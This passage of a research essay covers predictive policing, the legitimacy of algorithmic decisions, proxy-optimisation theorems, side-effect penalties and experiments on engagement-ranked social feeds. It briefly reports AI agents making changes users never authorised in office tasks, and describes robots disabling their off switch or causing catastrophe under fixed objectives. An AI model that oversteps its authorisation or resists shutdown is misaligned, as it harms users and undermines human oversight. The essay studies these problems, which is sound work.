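Public support also depends on who uses the software. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,200 American adults and found much more support for AI used by a local sheriff than by the FBI. Overall, support did not depend on whether the AI predicted crime by the public or looked for misconduct by officers. The researchers also found some evidence of lower support for predictive policing among Black Americans, as Jenkins would expect.

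Evidence from the courts is harder to fit to his account. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (2025) found that participants saw judges as more legitimate when they relied on their own expertise than when they used AI. But Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings than white or Hispanic participants, possibly because people who have experienced biased courts see AI as a check on the judge.

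Police may be able to reduce distrust by explaining their algorithms' recommendations. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments in which explanations increased trust regardless of their content. A smaller study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), found that the type of explanation made no major difference to how appropriately people trusted the system. One participant thought that nobody could train a system to do policing.

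None of these studies shows that residents withheld tips or refused to testify because software had planned the patrols. Many residents would not know that it had, since these patrols look like any others. They are more likely to notice what officers do with a prediction. Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* describes a Florida case in which a program that used school records, among other data, marked a boy as a likely offender although he had committed no serious offence. Officers came to his parents' home without warning, sometimes several times a day, until the family moved away. Visits like these would probably destroy a family's trust even if an officer had picked the boy without using software.

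Jenkins was more hopeful in 2023, when Peña interviewed him in *Predicting Crime* about a report he had co-written. He said these systems might help if police used them responsibly. He advised against forecasting offences such as loitering and drug possession, where past bias is most likely to have distorted the records, and wanted police to tell residents how the forecasts work. His magazine article had treated the loss of trust as inseparable in practice from the technology. If better data and more openness can prevent most of that loss, then the loss comes from how police use the technology, and Mesthene's mechanism does not explain it.

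### Where police use stands now

Several American cities have abandoned their early predictive policing systems. Los Angeles dropped PredPol and LASER after audits and public criticism, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026). Chicago's "heat list" of likely offenders and victims grew to more than 400,000 people, and Tech Policy Press' *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* reports that it included 56% of the city's Black men. Chicago ended the list in 2019 after the city's inspector general questioned whether it worked. New Orleans banned predictive policing software in 2020.

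But other police forces, from Argentina to Germany, are still buying such tools, Spitler wrote in 2026. Some British projects also try to predict crime hotspots, according to SPRITE+'s *Policing and AI*.

Some current systems use much more than crime records. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, 404 Media reported in September 2026 that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass what they find to local police, who pull over drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime. A driver may never learn that a prediction led to the stop, and then he cannot dispute the prediction, even if he trusts the police.

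### Correct decisions that people cannot contest

The philosopher John Danaher gave a reason in 2016 to object to such decisions even when they are correct and the public is content. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He does not mean that computers seize power, and officials may still approve every decision. In outline, his argument is:

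1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

This concern is separate from privacy, because people might agree to every use of their data and still not understand how a system produces its outputs.

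Danaher compares public decision-making to an Amazon warehouse where software stores each product wherever there is space. Very different products end up side by side, so no human could find anything without the software. Workers understand why the company uses it, and it works well. Danaher fears that governments could come to depend on software in the same way when they exercise power over people.

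He gives three reasons why such systems are hard to scrutinize. Companies and governments keep them secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers may not be able to explain, and each new program usually runs on top of many others. Even if a few experts understood the whole system, everyone else would still have to accept decisions they could not follow. Human review may not help much, because an official who cannot interpret a recommendation has little basis for overruling it.

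These reasons apply to some systems more than others. PredPol's basic formula fits on one line, so a city could have explained it to residents. A system that finds patterns in millions of bank records might be much harder to explain, even if the police wanted to.

Danaher's argument also shows why a rise in trust is not enough for legitimacy. If an explanation makes people more trusting regardless of its content, a police force could win trust with one too vague for anyone to check. On Danaher's view, this would not make its decisions any more legitimate. A system that residents could inspect and challenge might be legitimate even if many of them disliked it.

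Good outcomes are not enough to make a decision legitimate. If they were, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. Some people would argue that patients take medicines without understanding the chemistry, so perhaps residents can accept safer streets without understanding the forecasts. But drivers cannot refuse a police stop the way patients can refuse a medicine. Danaher agrees that outcomes count, and he does not want governments simply to reject algorithms. He thinks they could help understaffed tax offices catch evaders, for example, and might reduce officials' hidden biases.

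A right to appeal is a better answer. Few drivers understand how a breath-testing device works, but a driver who fails a test can challenge the result in court, and experts can examine the device. Perhaps it is enough that someone independent can check and reverse a decision. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose and must be able to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions, though he does not expect them to know every detail.

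People need much of the same information to appeal effectively. A driver cannot show that a prediction used someone else's bank records unless he knows which records it used. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a British campaign, asks police to tell people when an AI-assisted decision affects them and to give them enough information to understand and challenge it.

Appeals also work better for decisions about individuals than for decisions about places. Someone on a heat list could ask a court to remove his name, but when software doubles the patrols on a street, no resident has received a decision to appeal. Residents can still put political pressure on the police, as campaigners in Los Angeles did, if they know the system exists.

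Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy only when it leads the government to violate people's rights or the obligations it owes them. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the way that human rulers do, so he concludes that critics need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

That difficulty would be greatest if software governed without people. In policing, people still choose the system and act on its predictions, and they owe the public an explanation whether or not the software is required to provide one. A police chief who cannot explain why her officers stopped a driver has failed in her own duty.

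## Why optimising a stated objective can drive down the values it leaves out

A crime-forecasting program's objective leaves out residents' trust, so its designers could improve the forecasts for years without noticing that trust was falling. Most AI systems have a gap like this, because people care about many things and designers can measure only some of them. AI safety researchers have worked out conditions under which a system that keeps improving on its stated objective must eventually leave people worse off.

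### A feed with ten units of space

Suppose a company has 10 units of space in a social media feed. It fills e units with engaging items, such as jokes and quarrels, and the other d units with informative ones, such as local news. Users value both kinds, but each extra item of one kind adds less value than the last, so let the feed's true value to them be √e + √d. The company can count clicks but can't easily tell how well informed its users are, so it sets its ranking system to maximise √e alone.

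| Engaging items (e) | Informative items (d) | Proxy (√e) | True value (√e + √d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving from two engaging items to five helps everyone. If the company surveyed its users then, it would find that they liked the feed more as clicks rose, which would be good evidence for its proxy. After that, informative items are so scarce that losing one hurts users more than gaining another engaging item helps them. By e = 8, users are only as well off as they were at e = 2, and the last two engaging items added cause most of the harm. The proxy rises the whole time, so the company's own figures never show the harm.

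### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot, which then changes the world step by step. They assume that:

- the human's utility U rises with every attribute;
- resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are possible, and more of one attribute uses up resources that could have gone to another;
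- each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall;
- the robot maximises a fixed proxy that rises with each attribute it includes and ignores at least one of the others;
- the robot eventually gets the proxy as high as resources allow.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final. The robot removes all the informative items only because something else in their space would earn more clicks.

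Users could still gain overall despite this result. If they cared twice as much about engaging items, so that the true value were 2√e + √d, going from e = 2 to e = 10 would raise it from 5.66 to 6.32, although stopping at e = 8 would have raised it further, to 7.07.

The second result gives the conditions for a guaranteed loss. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. More exactly, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then leaves utility below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if these sets are not all closed and bounded, the guarantee fails for some proxies.

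Diminishing returns are a common reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the amount of the attribute and C measures the resources used. In the feed, the sensitivity of engaging items is 1/(2√e). At e = 2 it is 0.35, compared with 0.18 for informative items, so the swap increases value. At e = 5 the two sensitivities are equal, and each further swap reduces value. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows.

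The feed's losses stop at 3.16 because it cannot hold fewer than zero informative items. Losses can be unlimited only if something can keep getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is the hardest of these to measure, and a community can go from friendly to hostile to violent. In their simulation, the total value rose and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

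### When optimising a proxy is harmless

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the proxy wholly ignores some attributes. People also click on local news, so an engagement proxy gives it some weight. If an informative item attracts half as much engagement as an engaging one, the proxy becomes √e + ½√d, and a system that maximises it stops at e = 8. The true value there is 4.24, the same as at the start. A proxy that captures part of what people value can therefore prevent the worst result, even if nobody designed it to.

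The total amount of resources might also grow. If people read twice as much, the feed has 20 units of space, and even a feed with only engaging content is worth 4.47 to them. But the extra reading takes time from other things, such as sleep or reading a newspaper, and the calculation for the feed doesn't include that loss.

A separate line of research deals with Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a proxy M as the true goal G plus an error ξ, and examines what happens to G under selection for ever higher M. If G and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves, with variances of 4 and 1, G averages about 80% of M among cases with very high M, so selecting for higher M keeps raising G on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although M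 becomes almost useless for telling the top cases apart.

The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. Most of the highest scores then come from error. A post might get a million clicks because it is superb reporting, but if false and infuriating posts reach that number more often, a company that promotes the most-clicked posts will mostly promote false and infuriating ones. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

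Very capable AI may make the problem worse. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how an AI system reaches them. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system will produce a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They also prove that limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, much as stopping the feed at e = 5 does. Finding the right amount is hard in both cases because the proxy does not indicate when to stop.

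### Penalties for side effects

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made "negative side effects" a standard research problem in AI safety. They imagined a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything in the room that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. Most later proposals have this form:

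adjusted reward = R − λ × D

R is the reward for the task, D measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and λ sets how much that change counts.

In the feed, D could be the number of informative items lost from the original eight. If λ is 0.1, the system still removes all eight, and if λ is 0.4, it removes none, so users miss the gain from a more even mix. A value of about 0.22 stops the feed near e = 5, but a designer could choose that value only by knowing how much users care about informative items, which the company could not measure.

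Even the change a robot causes in a room is difficult to measure. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot penalised for any departure from the room's initial state would also resist changes made by people. The penalty can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot did nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is halfway through lifting a heavy box.

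Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called *attainable utility preservation*. It penalises the robot for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. The adjusted reward for taking action a in situation s is:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the robot could do at some other goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the other goals are polishing the vase and watering a plant, and the robot could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. Driving through the vase reduces the first score to 0, so the penalty is the 10 points lost divided by the original total of 20, or 0.5. If λ is 0.6, it scales this penalty to 0.3, which lowers the value of the straight route from 1 to 0.7. The robot will then prefer a detour worth 0.9 that leaves both scores unchanged.

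The other goals do not have to include the one the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in their small simulated grid worlds as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect. Breaking things tends to make many goals harder to achieve at once. The formula also penalises gains in ability, such as when a robot disables its off switch and becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

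### Side effects of AI agents

These penalties came from work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. For AI agents, researchers have mostly looked for side effects when testing the finished system, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 12.8% of those successful runs they also changed something the user had not authorised. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting might cancel the whole series. Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On clear requests, the figure was 4.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the user's goal almost equally often, but DeepSeek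 V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of all runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Later models may do better.

Training can reduce such behaviour if a computer can recognise it. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) rewarded a small language model for completing tasks on a computer and penalised specific bad actions, such as destructively deleting files. Violations fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66, with no clear change in the success rate, which was low in both cases. When they penalised bad actions without rewarding success, the agents learned to do nothing.

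Both studies replace the do-nothing baseline with explicit rules about what an agent may do. These rules work well for a cancelled meeting but not for a council's queue of complaints. They would allow every letter, because each resident authorised her own and the chatbot changed nothing else.

### From a robot to a society

There is no agreed baseline for measuring a system's side effects on society. A feed ranked by predicted clicks could be compared with one that shows the newest posts first, with the ranking the company used last year, or with no feed at all, in which case people might watch television or open a rival app. Someone who thinks the old newspapers were fair will choose a different baseline from someone whose views those newspapers ignored.

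Turner and colleagues compared three baselines, and each has a problem when applied to a feed. The first is the starting state, society before the feed existed, so the feed would also be penalised for every later change it did not cause. The second is today's society as it would have been without the feed, which nobody can observe. The third is what would happen if the feed stopped acting now. This is the most practical, but a company that had spent ten years making politics angrier would have no reason to repair the damage, because calming the public would also be penalised as a change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses baselines to measure impact, not to judge whether things have got better or worse.

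Harm may also come from many systems that each do very little. Attainable utility preservation would barely penalise a chatbot for writing one complaint letter, however long the council's queue became, because the chatbot could still do everything it could do before. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Großmann argues more generally that individually aligned systems can still form a harmful collective.

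Even a single assistant can harm people its designers did not consider. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, both with this assistant and with a reference assistant that had not learned to help the user. Depending on the set-up, the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant in 27% to 96% of the environments. Older measures can miss this loss because a place may remain reachable even when the bystander depends on someone else to open the way.

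The simulated bystanders did not adapt to the assistant's actions, whereas real people might complain or get assistants of their own. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm, so the result does not imply that better AI must disempower bystanders. But it shows how an office assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for one manager could do its job perfectly while leaving her colleagues with nowhere to meet.

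Slow effects are another difficulty. Turner and colleagues found that their basic method gave too small a penalty when an action's main effect came later, and a version of it failed a test in which the robot could disable its off switch. One remedy is to simulate several steps ahead, which is feasible in a grid world whose rules are fully known, but nobody can simulate a country's politics for ten years with and without a feed.

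The most basic objection to a general penalty on side effects is that people often want technology to change society. Amodei and colleagues thought side effects would be bad on average because the existing state of the world may reflect what people want. That is reasonable for a tidy office, but a country may have laws that half its people want to repeal, and an app that helps them organise does its job by changing things. A penalty for changing people's political opinions would discourage good arguments as well as manipulation. To separate good changes from bad ones, designers would have to say which values matter and how much, but they turned to a general penalty because they couldn't do that.

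Amodei and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and noted that a side effect everyone likes does not need to be corrected.

### Whose values count?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever this does to other people. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The difference between the two consists of externalities, the system's effects on people other than its operator, which can be beneficial or harmful.

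In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed. He had given the system too narrow a goal, so this is a failure of direct alignment. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and carries on. The recommender is doing what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment, even though the software and the harm could be the same in both versions.

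Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model best fits the case in which Mark is dismayed, because the model has one human, who loses something he values. If the company in the feed example cares only about clicks, its proxy leaves out nothing the company values. Informative items still disappear, but users and the public bear the loss. The theorem applies to society's loss only if society has a single utility function, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining many people's preferences to future work.

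That problem has no general solution. Suppose three residents rank a newest-first feed (N), an engagement-ranked feed (E) and a feed chosen by editors (C). The first prefers N to E to C, the second E to C to N, and the third C to N to E. Two prefer N to E, two prefer E to C, and two prefer C to N, so the majority preference forms a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method short of dictatorship can satisfy a few mild conditions and always produce a consistent collective ranking.

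*Aligned with Whom?* therefore sets a lower standard, under which a system should respect preferences that people broadly share, such as saving lives. Where people disagree, social alignment doesn't determine what a system should do, and politics has to settle the matter or leave operators free to choose. Korinek and Balwit allow for some externalities. An AI system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may be worth having, if society would accept that balance.

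This standard is sensible but covers less of democratic life than one might hope. Almost everyone would object to a feed that caused riots, but people disagree much more about whether a feed does harm when it makes politics both livelier and angrier.

### Revising the objective

One objection is that companies can change their objectives. They often revise their ranking formulas, and a company that saw informative items disappearing could add them to the formula. Despite their result about catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a faulty objective were benign and that designers could typically fix the objective.

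Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision can work. In this version of their model, the human looks at the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. Each new proxy includes the attributes that are most sensitive at that moment. In the feed, the company would start by promoting engaging items, check after each unit, and stop at e = 5, when the two kinds became equally valuable. The guarantee of improvement depends on several conditions:

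1. The human knows which attributes currently matter most.
2. The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks.
3. The robot reduces omitted attributes only when this helps the proxy. If it might also waste them, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately.
4. The human remains able to change the proxy or turn the robot off.

Slow change is perhaps the easiest condition to arrange, since a company can test a new ranking on a few users before giving it to everyone. But a short test may miss effects that take years to develop or appear only when most people use the feed. If the company doesn't check again until the feed has gone from e = 2 to e = 10, the full loss will already have happened.

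In the example, the company could then move back to e = 5, but real damage may not be reversible. If a local newspaper has closed because the feed stopped sending it readers, changing the formula will not reopen it. Turner and colleagues developed their penalty to keep a robot from doing something that would make a later correction useless.

Knowing what matters can also get harder with time, because an AI system may change the preferences by which people later judge it, as Großmann points out. After five years of seeing mostly engaging items, users might tell a survey that they don't miss the local news. Some of them would be right, but others would say so because they had forgotten what it was for.

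Even if all four conditions hold, the revision won't happen unless someone wants it. In the case where Mark knows about the polarisation and carries on, he doesn't want it. A law could require his company to keep enough informative items in the feed, but the regulator would then have to decide which items are informative and how many are enough.

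## Feeds ranked for engagement and public debate

Real social media feeds draw on far more than two kinds of post, and nobody knows each post's true value to users or to a country's politics. But researchers have compared feeds ranked for *engagement* (measured activity such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time) with feeds ranked in other ways. These comparisons test whether a recommender system can meet its stated objective and still harm public debate.

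### How a feed ranks posts

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements. Entertainment is too vague a goal for choosing between two posts, so engineers train models to predict specific reactions.

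X published much of its ranking code in 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it worked:

1. The system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows.
2. A simple model discards the less promising ones.
3. A larger model predicts how likely the user is to like each remaining post, repost it, reply to it and so on.
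4. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

The score is S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k and wₖ is its weight. In 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a report about a new bus route, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. With weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, the report scores about 0.21. She has only a 4% chance of liking a post that insults her party and a 2% chance of reposting it, but a 4% chance of replying. That post scores 0.58 and ranks above the report. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5. If the other weights stayed the same, the report would score 0.12 and the insult 0.24, so the insult would still rank first.

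The ranking system forecasts the probability of each reaction, and the company decides how much weight each reaction gets. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, since writing one takes more effort than clicking "like". In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 46% of the engagement with posts that linked to credible sources, compared with 33% for posts that linked to less credible sources and drew the same total engagement.

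But people also reply to argue. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that the posts people liked or reposted usually fitted the values they said they held. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and those Democrats replied to tended slightly to conflict with their stated values. Replies were under 7% of the reactions in the study, so this result rests on little data. Still, it suggests a high reply weight could reward both thoughtful conversation and quarrels.

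### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. According to internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen copied and The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, Facebook also made the change because staff were worried that people were commenting and sharing less.

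According to the documents, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. A holiday photo with 100 likes would have earned 100 points, while a post about immigration that drew ten long, angry comments would have earned 300. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the people involved were. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, interpret the change as increasing both the reward for active engagement and personalisation.

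Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was having "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Some parties that had made this shift said they worried about its effect on democracy.

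The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had counted an angry-face emoji as five times a like when ranking posts. Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. The company reduced the emoji's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and violent content, and were as active as before.

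Another fix met more resistance. Facebook had been boosting posts that it expected to set off long chains of resharing. It had stopped doing this for posts about politics and health, and staff wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to a 2020 memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it if that materially reduced the company's measure of meaningful social interactions. The company's researchers had by then described the harm to its leaders, so it was at most a "permitted outcome" in de Zwart's sense.

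The documents are good evidence of what Facebook knew, but weaker evidence of how the ranking affected politics. The parties were explaining their own behaviour, and a party that wants to attack its rivals has a reason to blame an algorithm.

### What engagement ranking amplified on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's ranking more directly. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants then rated these tweets in random order.

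The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the newest-first tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the newest-first ones. Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side.

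To check whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest-first ones, by 0.18. In Twitter's own tests, the ranking had made people spend more time on the platform, so it held their attention while choosing political tweets that they valued less.

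Asking users what they want has a drawback too. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed might be more pleasant to read but worse for deliberation, which requires people to hear their opponents' reasons.

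Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap between what people value and what the ranking promotes. They studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and compared the values each person professed, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's professed values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with the values the ranking boosted. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

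An experiment on Bluesky, a platform that lets users install feeds made by other people, makes it less likely that these patterns come from something peculiar to one company. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. After the election, the engagement-ranked feed showed 57.3% more political posts than the newest-first feed. It also showed more moral and emotional content.

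### Turning the algorithm on and off

Showing people angrier posts might not change what they think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using X's newest-first feed, and the rest had been using the default ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it.

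Among people who started on the newest-first feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their opinions more conservative. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

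Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Among people who started on the ranked feed, those who switched to newest-first differed from those who stayed by about one percentage point or less on the same questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off changed *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side.

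Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect partly to the accounts people chose to follow. The algorithm showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some of them began following those activists. Their newest-first feeds then also contained more conservative posts, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed its influence. But people who had chosen the newest-first feed may have differed from other users in ways the researchers did not measure, such as wanting more control, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

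The asymmetry may help explain an earlier result. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to move randomly chosen users to a newest-first feed for three months. They studied more than 20,000 people on each platform. The users they moved spent much less time on the platforms. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less abuse on Facebook. Their political attitudes and affective polarisation did not detectably change. If years of ranking had already shaped which accounts these people followed, three months without it might not undo the effect.

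There are other possible explanations. X is more political than Facebook. Critics also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the experiment may have compared the newest-first feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual. Facebook's ranking may also have had little effect on attitudes.

It is also unclear whether ranking for engagement caused the conservative shift on X. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that the company's ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries even before Elon Musk bought the company. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) concludes that right-leaning accounts may have gained visibility because they posted more agitating content or because Musk paid attention to them. Only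 the first explanation would be a side effect of ranking for engagement. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) attributes the prominence of Germany's political extremes partly to engagement and partly to unknown factors linked to party.

### Removing hostile posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the position of hostile political posts while leaving the feed algorithm on. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that used a language model to score political posts for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down some people's feeds and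 adding them to other people's feeds.

People who saw about 91% fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw 23% more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anything from nearly zero to four degrees. The researchers did not measure how long the warming lasted.

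This result is compatible with the finding by Gauthier and colleagues that switching feeds left affective polarisation unchanged, because the two experiments used different baselines. A newest-first feed still contains hostile posts if people follow hostile accounts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues compared X's usual feed with one that had almost no hostile posts near the top. They showed that hostile posts make people colder towards their opponents, but not that X's ranking caused those posts to appear.

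Removing the posts seems to have had little effect on engagement. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people in the published study whose feeds had fewer of these posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The preprint also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking that promotes politics may therefore also promote hostility, even when the hostility adds little engagement.

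### What experiments on individuals can miss

All these experiments changed what some people saw while everyone else kept using the platform as before, so they could not measure how ranking affects what people write. Suppose 20% of a party's posts are attacks. The platform starts ranking by comments, the party notices that attacks reach more people, and it raises their share to 60%. Attacks now make up 60% of the party's posts in a newest-first feed and 70% in a ranked feed, which favours them. An experiment that moves one voter between the feeds would measure the ten-point difference but miss the rise of at least 40 points that voters on both feeds have seen.

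Milli and colleagues make this point about their own audit and about the 2020 experiments. The Polish party's account describes such a change. If the account is accurate, the ranking could still have affected politics even if switching individual feeds produced a null result.

To study such effects, D'Ignazi and colleagues built a small news site as a model. Each participant clicked on one article in a ranked list and could then highlight it, much as people like or share a post. Each click raised an article's rank for later readers. One version of the site gave a large bonus for highlights and kept largely separate rankings for left, centre and right, while the other had neither feature. People with more extreme views highlight more often, so with the bonus their favourite articles rose to the top of their side's list, where moderates clicked on them. What people read became more extreme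 and more divided, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed. In the strongest version they simulated, one highlight counted for as much as 100 extra clicks.

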